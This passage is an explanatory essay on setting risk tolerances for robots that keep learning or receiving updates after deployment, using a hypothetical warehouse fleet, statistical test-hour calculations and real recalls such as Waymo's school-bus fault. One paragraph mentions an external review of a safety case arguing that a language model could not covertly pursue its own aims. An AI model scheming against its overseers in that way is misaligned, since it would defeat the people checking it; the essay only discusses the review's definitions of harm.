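# Risk tolerance and guardrails for robots that keep changing after deployment

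## How robots change after deployment, and why that adds uncertainty

An evolving robot is one whose makers intend its behaviour to go on changing after it enters service, through learning, new skills or software updates that the robot keeps. Most robots don't change this way. Around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and the typical one sprays car bodies or assembles circuit boards in the same way all day, as Rachman, Lemon and Brady of Google DeepMind report in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026). Newer robots run on a policy, the learned part of the robot that turns observations such as camera images into actions. A maker can retrain the policy on better data and send the result to every robot in service. The robots may well get better at their work, but the safety evidence came from tests of the old policy, so whoever runs them knows less about how they might hurt someone than before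 the update.

### Freezing a robot or letting it adapt

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, use a parcel delivery robot that travels on city sidewalks to illustrate the difficulty. The robot has to find the edges of the sidewalk, because if it misses one on a busy street it may roll into traffic. Sidewalks vary a great deal, but an operator can reduce the variation by sending the robot out only in fair weather, on a few downtown streets with similar paving. There is then less to test, and the tests cover most of what the robot will meet. However, these limits also mean that the robot delivers few parcels, and Diemert and Weber remark that the safest delivery robot would stay in the garage and make no deliveries at all.

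Then the city paints some of the kerbs bright red to mark no-stopping zones. The robot hasn't changed, but it may no longer recognise the edge of the sidewalk. Its test results were sound for the streets as they were before the painting. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change over time in the environment, the hardware or the inputs that makes earlier evidence less valid. A robot that adapts could switch to settings tuned for other surfaces, or learn from experience to recognise the red edge, and keep delivering. But nobody has tested it in its new state. If it has learned that red paint marks the edge of a sidewalk, it might misread a red cycle lane.

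*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial from a reward signal, should keep learning after deployment because the world around them keeps changing. A system's own actions alter its surroundings, seasons change, hardware ages, owners and regulators revise what they want, and situations arise that no finite training phase covered. Even a factory arm that repeats one task loses accuracy as its joints wear. In a small simulation where friction built up in a pendulum's joint, a fixed policy failed, while one that went on learning kept its performance. The paper rejects the case for freezing, which is that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list the ways it fails and work out bounds on its performance before it meets the public. It concludes that a frozen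 system either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks.

This argument is right about drift but weaker as a case for letting robots learn without pause. Behdin and colleagues use two commercial examples, Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, and Lyft's software for matching drivers with riders. A bad action in those systems leads to a rejected suggestion or a slow pickup. A robot's bad action can break someone's hand, which no reset can undo. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists costly and irreversible trials among the reasons self-improvement is harder for robots than for software. Behdin and colleagues also limit their claim to systems with a trustworthy reward signal. A warehouse robot gets such a signal about its picks many times a day but hopefully almost never about injuries, so it has very little reward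 data on the outcome that matters most.

An operator can also retrain a robot periodically and freeze its policy between updates. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way of learning. Performance declines between updates and recovers at each one, but engineers get a fixed policy to test before each release. For a robot that works near people, this looks like a good trade when conditions change slowly compared with the time testing takes, but a poor one when they can change overnight, such as when a city repaints its kerbs.

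### Five kinds of change

Robots change in several ways after deployment, and some of these changes weaken the evidence far more than others. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts and everything it has learned stays fixed, from a slow loop of hours to months, in which updates take effect.

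Adjustment within one run belongs to the fast loop. For example, a robot that drops a box works out another grip and tries again, but it retains none of this after the job ends. Zhou and colleagues do not count such adjustment as improvement. Commercial robots do it constantly. Tests of the unchanged system can cover it if they force the robot to replan.

Retained memory and skills persist after the run ends, but the weights (the numbers inside the trained network) don't change. One research system that Zhou and colleagues describe, ASPIRE, keeps a library of guidance that a coding agent reads when it writes the robot's program for a new task. Its developers built the library on short simulated tasks and then applied it to longer ones. Another, Lifelong Robot Library Learning, groups the robot's programs by similarity, extracts shared skills from them and rewrites the older programs to use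 those skills, so a new skill can change how the robot does an old job. Robots with simple memory, such as household vacuum cleaners that store a floor plan, have been on sale for years, but skill libraries like these are still at the research stage.

On-robot learning updates a model's weights using the robot's own trials. In HIL-SERL, a research system, a robot learned to grasp a USB connector and insert it, while a learned classifier labeled each attempt a success or a failure. Such classifiers can be wrong, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a system can keep a harmful change if a failure is mistaken for a success. On-robot learning is still mostly confined to research. Nguyen and colleagues find that most humanoid systems stay frozen after deployment. In most of the robot learning that Zhou and colleagues survey, people still collect the data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and decide which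 updates to adopt.

In commercial use, learned robots mostly change when their maker gathers records from robots in service, trains a new version on its own computers, and sends it to the whole fleet. Learned policies have reached paying customers. Nomagic, a Warsaw firm, runs a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into actions, in live warehouses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* that, by the firm's own count, its robots now get stuck and need a person about half as often as before.

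In the best-documented case of a pushed update going wrong, the robotaxi company Waymo issued a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that made them move on when they were blocking a priority vehicle such as a bus, and it had caused no known trouble of this kind. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus's extended stop arm as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, dates the release's broad deployment to mid-September and the first known event to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and a fix reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. There were 12 citations and no collisions.

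The hazard came from an old feature acting on new inputs, not from the part that Waymo had changed, so a test of the prediction method alone could easily have missed it. The same outcome was also still possible in other ways after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

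A robot's operating domain, the set of places, tasks and conditions in which it may work (called the operational design domain in standards), can be extended without any change to its software. Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before it added freeways. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because the software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. The recall followed incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, and service on surface streets continued as normal, as ABC13 Houston reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488, partly because cars had again entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Days earlier, California's motor vehicle department had barred the cars from the state's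 freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

### A warehouse fleet and the vocabulary of safety

A hypothetical warehouse runs 200 mobile robots, each a wheeled base with an arm. Each robot works 4,000 hours a year, near people who pack, restock and make repairs. A learned policy controls the base and the arm. The maker wants to update it often, because packaging and shelving change and because every failed pick can help improve the next version. A fleet of this scale is ordinary. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 cases a week (*Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The logistics firm GXO plans to bring in up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed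 (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

Diemert and Weber use safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard, which is a state of the system that, together with the worst conditions around it, will lead to an accident. In this warehouse, an arm that swings a heavy box at head height across an aisle is a hazard even when the aisle is empty. Risk combines how often harm happens with how severe it is.

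The warehouse will put guardrails and monitors between the policy and the people. A guardrail blocks, alters or replaces the robot's actions while it runs. For example, a limiter slows the base when a scanner picks up someone close by. A monitor detects danger, failure or broken assumptions and raises a warning, for example when the camera images no longer resemble those in the training data. A person or guardrail has to act on the warning to prevent harm. An unsafe demand is an occasion when the policy proposes an action that would cause harm unless a guardrail stopped it. A fleet can have many unsafe demands and no injuries as long as the guardrails work.

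Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all these measures are in place. Residual uncertainty is what people still do not know about that risk, including whether the argument for the robot's safety is complete and valid. Suppose two warehouses will injure people at the same rate, but one uses a policy that has run for five years and the other uses a policy released on Monday. Their residual risk is equal, but the second has more residual uncertainty because there is much less evidence of its injury rate. A risk tolerance therefore needs to include both the highest rate of a specified harm that those responsible will accept and the confidence they require that the fleet stays below that rate.

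A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the fleet, it would specify the policy version, the guardrails and the aisles. Updates involve two separate decisions. Acceptance makes an update the new starting point for further development, and release permits it to move real arms under stated conditions. If a release goes badly, the maker can order a rollback, which returns the software, but not the hardware, to an earlier approved version. If a technician has replaced a gripper in the meantime, the old version may no longer behave as it did, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out.

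### Chance, ignorance and the safety argument

Some uncertainty about the fleet would remain no matter how much anyone studied it. Whether a worker steps out from behind a rack in a given second is, for practical purposes, chance. Engineers call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not yet knowing an answer that exists. *UncerTax* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the uncertainties of self-adaptive robots, gives sensor noise as an example of the first kind and an incomplete map as an example of the second. It classes frequent software updates as epistemic, which seems right, because a tester could find out whether the new policy reaches across the aisle when a shelf is empty. But every update raises more questions like this, and last month's answers were about a different policy.

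*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) defines assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. There may be too little evidence, the reasoning from evidence to claim may be flawed, or the claim itself may be the wrong one. An initially sound argument may also stop holding as the system, its environment and society's expectations change. Changes in the environment and expectations affect even a robot that is never updated, but the makers of an evolving robot also change the system itself.

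Two related problems add to the uncertainty caused by changes after deployment. Specification uncertainty means nobody has fully written down what safe behaviour is. The instruction "Keep clear of people" does not specify how far away to stay, how fast to move, or what to do when a worker reaches into the robot's tray. Technical uncertainty means the components perform unpredictably, for instance when glare affects a camera.

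Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace assurance uncertainty to several sources. The environment is too complex and changeable for anyone to model completely. The robot's observations of it are partial and noisy because sensors have limited range and resolution. The robot then interprets those observations with models that may be wrong. Burton and Herd add that assurance is also a kind of observation. Test results give engineers an incomplete view of the robot's policy, much as cameras give the policy an incomplete view of the warehouse.

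How much the gaps matter depends on where they lie, which Burton and Herd classify using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose the maker tests a new policy on 10,000 picks. At level 1, the results of single picks vary by chance. At level 2, the measured failure rate has a confidence interval. At level 3, the evidence may be incomplete because the 10,000 picks may not resemble what the fleet will encounter. At level 4, people may not understand what makes the policy succeed or fail, so engineers lack reliable numbers and rely on judgement. More picks of the same sort narrow the confidence interval but do little to reduce uncertainty at levels 3 and 4.

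*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that safety claims apply to a specific policy, robot body and set of operating conditions. An update can change how the policy behaves, leave a monitor badly calibrated, or make a guardrail incompatible with the policy it is supposed to check. This can happen without anyone noticing. For example, some policies express their movements on a scale that the training software computes from the data. Retraining on new data shifts that scale, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* observes that a limit set in the old coordinates then needs rechecking. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that certification based on one snapshot before deployment suits such systems poorly. It proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence holds, so that people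 can see which claims a change has undermined.

Burton and McDermid wrote about automated driving and considered only machine learning that does a specific job in a well-defined context. They excluded end-to-end learning because it would raise too many further questions. A network that turns camera images and conversational instructions directly into arm movements is close to what they excluded. Their categories still fit the warehouse fleet, but uncertainty at the deeper levels is likely to be greater there than in the systems they considered.

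### Why small error rates matter

A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day, Rachman and colleagues calculate. Those mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Most mistakes in a warehouse are dropped or misplaced boxes. Only a small share of the 100 matter for safety, and the success rate alone is not enough to determine the size of that share.

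So a robot's success rate can improve while the robot becomes more dangerous. If an update raises the rate to 99.5%, the daily mistakes fall to 50. But if a few of those 50 are reaches towards a person, where before there were none, the update has made things worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns more generally that a net gain can hide failures in cases the previous version handled. Nomagic's halving of calls for human help is good for productivity but is little evidence either way about injuries. Robots might stall less because they grasp better, or because they keep going where the old version would have stopped, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

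Rare mistakes are also hard to catch in advance. A mistake that happens once in a million movements has about a 1% chance of turning up in a test of 10,000 movements, yet a single robot at the pace above would make it three or four times a year. The robots in a fleet all run the same policy, so they all have its faults. In Waymo's school bus recall, an estimated 100% of the 3,067 cars had the defect.

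## Setting a risk tolerance and the evidence it demands

Suppose the people responsible for the warehouse will accept one serious injury per 10 million robot-hours, and want 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. The 200 robots work a total of 800,000 hours a year, so at this rate they would cause an average of 0.08 serious injuries a year, or one every 12.5 years. This limit is illustrative, but other industries use limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a US aviation limit of one per billion flight-hours for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Burton and McDermid mention a European target of one hazardous event per 10 million hours for automated driving.

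The unit of a risk tolerance matters when the robot changes. Aviation regulators typically set a maximum probability per unit of exposure, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations. If the warehouse set its tolerance per pick, an update that doubled the robots' speed could double the injuries per hour and still comply. A tolerance per robot-hour would account for the higher speed, but a fleet that grew from 200 to 400 robots could still injure twice as many people without exceeding it. Burton and McDermid therefore expect that targets will need adjusting as use grows.

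### Four criteria for acceptable risk

British regulators mainly use the criterion "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), while the US and the EU use the absence of unreasonable risk, as Koopman and Widen explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). ALARP usually has two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, the owner must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, wording that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes from the British safety regulator. Suppose a better scanner would halve the fleet's 0.08 injuries a year, preventing 0.4 injuries over ten years. If the operator values preventing a serious injury at $1 million, that is worth $400,000, or $2,000 per robot. Under ALARP, the operator would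 have to buy the scanner at $2,000 per robot and probably at $4,000, but not at $200,000.

Updates keep changing what is practicable. Once the maker has a policy that reaches across the aisle less often, the operator needs a reason not to install it, so ALARP can favour installing an update as well as rejecting one. ALARP also relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. Van Veen (2014) points out in *Is it safe enough?* that people who grade risks on a matrix of probability and severity choose the matrix's values themselves.

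When one system replaces another, the usual criterion is that the new one must be at least as good overall (in French, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB). An evolving robot is compared with last month's version, so it can slowly get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, which covers medical software that its makers keep retraining. Approval tests often allow a new version to be slightly worse on some measure, and over a series of approvals these small losses can add up to a marked loss of accuracy. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules that did not control the error rate across the whole series. If each update may raise the warehouse's injury rate by 5%, ten updates can raise it by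 63%.

The operator can prevent this by comparing every update with a fixed reference, such as the first version to enter service or an absolute number. An update could still pass that check while undoing every improvement made since the reference was set, so it makes sense to compare it with the current version too.

Minimum endogenous mortality, a railway safety criterion described in the trade magazine Global Railway Review, limits the risk to each individual. It starts from the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year. Railway engineers commonly allow one technical system to add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to anyone's risk of death, and 1 in 10,000 to the risk of serious injury. The fleet's 0.08 serious injuries a year meets the injury limit only if at least 800 people share the risk equally. If 400 people work near the robots,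 each faces twice the limit. If better robots let the warehouse run with fewer staff, a tolerance per robot-hour allows the same total risk to fall on fewer people.

Positive risk balance means that the machine must do less harm than the people it replaces. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen trace it to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made it a condition for licensing automated cars. The comparison is hard because human drivers differ so much. Koopman (2024) notes in a talk that alcohol or drugs play a part in 28% of road deaths and that a 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times as safely as a 16-year-old. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile also varies about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules both take human driving as the baseline,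 but that the UN rule doesn't tie that baseline to the conditions in which the automated car will operate.

In the warehouse, the baseline would be people lifting and carrying the same boxes in the same aisles. The robots prevent the back strains that would make up many of those workers' injuries, but they introduce crushing injuries to bystanders. Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy". If a maker adds automatic emergency braking and a computer driver to a car at the same time, total harm may fall even though the computer drives worse than a person would with the same braking. Likewise, a warehouse that installs better scanners along with a new policy should compare the old and new policies using the new scanners for both.

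### Who sets the limit and who bears the risk

Makers and operators gain from a looser risk tolerance, but neither group works near the robots. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises an industry white paper for counting a risk as acceptable if the developing company accepts it and it meets legal and social criteria, which seems to give developers "an outsized vote". Regulators set part of the limit by law. The people who work near the robots, or their representatives, have a good claim to a say in the rest, since they bear the risk and may not be free to leave.

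Defining the harm matters as much as choosing the number. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its language models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The argument did not define severe harm, and the company had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. The reviewers answered that without a consensus in society, the company had to state what scale of harm it meant. They then had to adopt their own definition to do the review. The warehouse could have the same problem. If "serious" means a night in hospital, most broken fingers won't count, and an update could cause many of them without exceeding the tolerance. The parties should agree on a definition before anyone sees the results of a promising update.

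An average can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They cite a European Commission report which holds that no category of road user should face more risk, even if the total falls. In the warehouse, suppose 20 of the 400 people near the robots are technicians who reach into them for repairs, and those 20 bear half the total risk. Each technician then has about a 1 in 500 chance of serious injury a year, and everyone else about 1 in 9,500. An update could lower the fleet's average risk by making the aisles safer, even if it made the repair bay more dangerous.

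Separate limits for technicians, other staff and visitors would prevent that. They would also take longer to verify, because only the hours when a technician is near a robot provide evidence about the risk to technicians.

### From a tolerance to hours of evidence

Suppose serious injuries happen independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per hour. Divide T hours into n short intervals. The chance of an injury in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without an injury is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). A fleet whose true rate is exactly the tolerance, λ₀, therefore has a chance of e^(−λ₀T) of getting through T hours by luck, and a more dangerous fleet has a smaller chance. Setting that chance to 5% gives the hours needed:

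T = −ln(0.05) / λ₀ ≈ 3 / λ₀

After T hours without an injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is about 3/T. A fleet whose true rate is at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a fleet that passes has a 95% probability of being safe enough.

To show a rate of at most one serious injury per 10 million hours, the fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without one, which would take 37.5 years. By then the maker will have replaced the policy many times, and probably the robots too. Other fields have the same problem. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates that showing a space settlement has a 99% chance of surviving a century would take about 30,000 habitat-years without a catastrophic failure. The paper notes that aviation regulators combine a probability target with qualitative assurance rather than requiring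 a billion failure-free hours.

Nobody can verify the tolerance by counting injuries, then, but engineers can split it into two claims that they can test:

injury rate = rate of unsafe demands × chance that the guardrail fails on one

Suppose the guardrail fails on 1 unsafe demand in 1,000. The policy can then make up to one unsafe demand per 10,000 hours, or about 80 a year across the fleet, and still meet the risk tolerance. This calculation counts every unsafe demand that gets past the guardrail as a serious injury, which overstates the harm. By the same formula, showing that the policy meets this limit takes 30,000 fleet hours without an unsafe demand, which is 150 hours per robot, or about two weeks of normal operation.

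A test that allows one unsafe demand needs more hours. The chance of at most one event in T hours is e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 4.74, so the fleet needs about 47,400 hours with no more than one unsafe demand. The operator has to choose between these tests in advance. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which sets out rules for approving changes to self-improving software, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that collecting more data after a failed test does not make the result valid. Suppose the operator plans for 30,000 hours, sees one unsafe demand, and then extends the test to 47,400. A policy exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

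### Whether uncertainty should count against a robot

Twenty robots working normal hours in a test hall would need more than four months to reach a combined 30,000 hours. The deployed fleet could reach that total in two weeks, but with people around it. Whether to allow that depends partly on how much weight to give uncertainty.

Suppose policy A has a well-measured rate of one serious injury per 10 million hours. Engineers think a new policy, B, has a 90% chance of injuring almost nobody and a 10% chance of having a flaw that causes one serious injury per million hours. The expected harm is the same for both, 0.08 injuries a year. An injury is just as bad whether or not someone predicted the rate, so one could argue that the operator should be indifferent between them. Penalising B for its uncertainty would also favour whatever policy is already in service, even though A is sure to go on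 injuring people at the known rate.

There are reasons to penalise B anyway. The 10% is a judgement, usually made by the people who built the policy. They will also have picked B from several candidates because it did well in tests, so its test results probably overstate its true performance. If uncertainty carried no penalty, makers would have less reason to test. Injuries from a flaw in B would also cluster, because all 200 robots would have it at once, and some regulators give extra weight to clustered harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills 10.

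However, the operator can learn which kind of policy B is. With the same guardrail, a flawed B would make an unsafe demand every 1,000 robot-hours, or about every five hours with all 200 robots running. An operator who watches for unsafe demands would notice within a day or two and could roll B back. B's expected harm over the year would then be lower than A's. An operator who counts only injuries would wait 15 months on average for the first one.

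Uncertainty should count much more heavily when the operator can't resolve it before someone gets hurt. A policy flaw that causes frequent unsafe demands is easier to catch than a weakness in the guardrail. The guardrail weakness is much worse because unsafe demands can stay rare until the guardrail misses one.

### Upper bounds and positive trust balance

One way to account for uncertainty is to approve a policy only when the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe demands is below the limit. A policy with little evidence has a high upper bound, so it fails even if its observed rate is low. But this rule can't work for injuries before deployment, as the 37.5-year figure shows.

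Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose an alternative in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. They start from a circular problem: only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but nobody can justify deploying the car while that uncertainty remains. In their example, a developer has recorded 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from that record. There may be many different events this rare, and together they can be common.

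Under a positive trust balance, the developer must still show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, but may deploy while the error bars include unacceptable outcomes. In return, the developer must test as far as is practicable, follow rigorous engineering standards, use field data to find and fix problems, and maintain a strong safety culture. The field data must include near misses, because waiting for crashes would be too slow. Koopman and Wagner also rule out starting with low standards and relying on later updates to fix the bugs.

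One objection is that people near the machine bear a risk so that others can have better evidence. Koopman and Widen call it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to more risk for the sake of future ones. Near misses are also useful evidence only if they have the same causes as injuries. Safety culture is hard for an outsider to measure, and it may weaken under commercial pressure. The approach also suits evolving robots less well than stable products, because it relies on confidence growing over the system's life. With ten updates a year, each policy is in service for about five weeks, and the evidence about it becomes partly outdated when the next one replaces it.

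The upper-bound rule covers chance variation but not unrepresentative test hours, and it can delay an update that fixes a known danger. When Waymo's cars were passing school buses, weeks of extra testing would have prolonged the fault by weeks. Much of the testing also goes into distinguishing policies that are slightly too dangerous from those that are just safe enough. A policy with ten times the permitted rate of unsafe demands has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 10,000 hours without one. The other 20,000 hours mostly catch policies at one to three times the limit. Wrongly approving a policy at twice the limit and running it for a month adds about 0.007 expected injuries.

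For the warehouse, a mix of approaches looks best. The upper-bound rule suits unsafe demands, because the fleet can collect the evidence in weeks. The injury rate will stay unproven for decades, so there the operator has to rely on something like Koopman and Wagner's approach, with guardrails in place, near misses recorded and a rollback ready. If an update fixes a known danger, the operator should compare releasing it with leaving the danger in place, and can release it on less evidence if the old version is clearly worse.

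### What frequent updates cost

Each test carries some chance of approving a policy that is over the limit, and these chances add up. For two events A and B, the chance that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is at most P(A) + P(B). Adding further events one at a time gives the union bound:

P(at least one wrong approval in K tests) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

Here δ is the chance of a wrong approval in each test. The bound holds even if the tests are not independent, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each δ has to remain valid as the system changes. With ten updates at 5% each, the bound is 50%. If the tests were independent and every candidate were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 40%.

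To hold the total chance of error to 5% a year, the operator can allow each of the ten tests a 0.5% chance. Each test then takes −ln(0.005) × 10,000 hours, or about 53,000 hours. Testing K updates a year takes K × ln(20K) × 10,000 hours in total, and the fleet has 800,000 hours.

| Updates a year | Chance of error in each test | Hours for each update | Total hours | Share of the fleet's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
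| 1 | 5% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 4% |
| 5 | 1% | 46,100 | 230,000 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 53,000 | 530,000 | 66% |
| 14 | 0.36% | 56,300 | 789,000 | 99% |
| 15 | 0.33% | 57,000 | 856,000 | 107% |

The fleet can therefore support at most 14 updates a year, and at that rate it would spend almost the whole year running policies that have not yet passed testing. Even with ten updates, two thirds of all robot-hours would be test hours.

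These figures also assume that every candidate passes. Wu and colleagues count every test the operator begins, including failures, because each is another opportunity for error. Even a policy ten times safer than the limit has only a 59% chance of getting through 53,000 hours without an unsafe demand. To have a 90% chance, a policy must be about 50 times safer than the limit.

A budget of 5% a year also resets every January, so over ten years the bound on the chance of at least one wrong approval is again 50%. Wu and colleagues give a schedule that never needs to reset. It allots δ/[k(k+1)] to test k, so the total never exceeds δ, however many tests there are. The first test would take about 37,000 hours, the tenth 77,000 and the fiftieth 108,000. The hours grow slowly, but an operator with frequent updates would soon have to make fewer updates.

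The operator can reduce testing by combining several changes into one update, though a failure is then harder to trace. Improving the guardrail helps more. If it failed on only 1 demand in 10,000, the policy could make an unsafe demand as often as once every 1,000 hours, each of ten yearly tests would take 5,300 hours, and the fleet could support 104 updates a year. This is a good reason to work on a guardrail that stays the same while the policy changes.

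### Where the calculation can fail

The argument so far assumes that the guardrail fails only once in 1,000 unsafe demands, which needs its own evidence. By the same rule, engineers must present it with about 3,000 unsafe demands and see no failure. At the permitted rate of 80 a year, normal operation would take 37.5 years to supply them, as long as counting injuries would have taken. Engineers therefore have to stage the demands, for example by commanding the arm to swing at a dummy. Those tests are valid only if the staged demands resemble the ones the policy will produce in operation. If the claims about the rate of unsafe demands and the guardrail's failure rate each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, by the union bound. Holding that to 5% takes about 36,900 hours without an unsafe demand and 3,700 staged demands without a failure.

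An update can raise the guardrail's failure rate even if the guardrail itself doesn't change. Suppose a new policy reaches around shelves more often, so its unsafe demands occur where the scanner's view is poor and the guardrail fails 1 time in 100. The policy still makes only one unsafe demand per 10,000 hours, so it passes its test. But the injury rate is one per million hours, ten times the tolerance, or 0.8 serious injuries a year across the fleet. Even if only one in nine of the unsafe demands moved to such places, the injury rate would be double the tolerance. So the operator has to record the kinds of unsafe demands as well as their number, and test the guardrail again if the mix changes.

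The count may be too low if it comes only from the guardrail's own log, because the log omits any demand the guardrail failed to recognise, and those are the demands that hurt people. A separate check, such as having people review a sample of recordings, can estimate how many demands the log misses. If it misses half, 30,000 hours without a logged demand support a limit of one per 5,000 hours instead of one per 10,000. Zhou and colleagues recommend logging the actions a policy proposes separately from those the robot carries out, since frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy.

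Hours also differ in what they can show. Koopman and Wagner warn against test campaigns that consist of easy miles, and a quiet night shift in the warehouse would be similar. If technicians are near the robots for only 5% of the time, 30,000 hours of evidence about their safety takes 600,000 robot-hours, or nine months. A test that gives each robot 150 hours can't reveal a fault that appears only when a joint has worn for 2,000. Seasons matter too. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for controlling errors over a series of updates work only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and a warehouse in December is a different place from the same warehouse in February. (Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with new data, come up later, in connection with extending the robot's use.)

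### Budgeting for the risk of learning

A policy can injure people while it is still on trial, even if the operator later rejects it. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the risk of developing an improvement separately from the risk of using it. They include rejected trials, recovery and resetting in the physical risk, and treat wrongly approving an update as distinct from physical harm. The 5% limit on wrong approvals therefore doesn't limit injuries during trials.

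A tolerance per hour doesn't work well for trials either. A bad candidate may make an unsafe demand within its first ten hours, which is far above the permitted rate, but the expected harm is small if the operator stops it at once. A limit on expected injuries per trial makes more sense. If every trial stops at the first unsafe demand, each candidate makes at most one, however bad it is. With a guardrail that fails 1 time in 1,000, the expected harm per trial is at most 0.001 injuries.

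The tolerance allows the fleet 0.08 serious injuries a year. The operator could allocate 0.02 of this to trials, enough for 20 candidates, and 0.06 to approved policies. If ten candidates pass after 53,000 hours each, about 270,000 robot-hours remain for approved policies, and slightly fewer once the failed trials are counted. At the maximum permitted rate, those hours would account for 0.027 injuries. Adding the 0.02 for trials gives a total of at most 0.047, which leaves 0.033 to allow for errors in the estimates.

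That margin disappears quickly if the assumptions fail. If the guardrail fails 1 time in 100 on a new policy's demands, 20 trials could cause 0.2 expected injuries, two and a half times the allowance for the whole year. Stopping a trial slowly also adds risk. If a candidate policy makes one unsafe demand every ten robot-hours and the operator needs an hour to notice and stop it, 200 robots will make about 20 more unsafe demands in that hour, while ten robots will make about one. A trial should therefore start with a few robots and add more as operating hours accumulate.

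Starting small also concentrates the risk on the people who work near those few robots. They face every candidate when it is least tested, while the whole warehouse benefits from the ones that pass. The operator can move the trials between areas, keep people further away during the first hours, and apply the individual limit to trial areas separately. If the staff there would exceed their limit, the operator has to run fewer trials, even if the fleet's total budget allows more.

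## Deciding what may change and what must stay fixed

Testing an update takes far fewer hours when a strong guardrail stays in place while the policy changes. To rely on this, the operator has to decide in advance which parts of the robot may change, and write the decision down. The operator lists every part that can change, checks whether it affects a safety function, sets bounds on the permitted changes, and states what evidence each change needs. A part that isn't on the list stays as it is until someone adds it. Some laws treat planned changes differently from unplanned ones, so regulators may also want to see the list.

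### Writing the list

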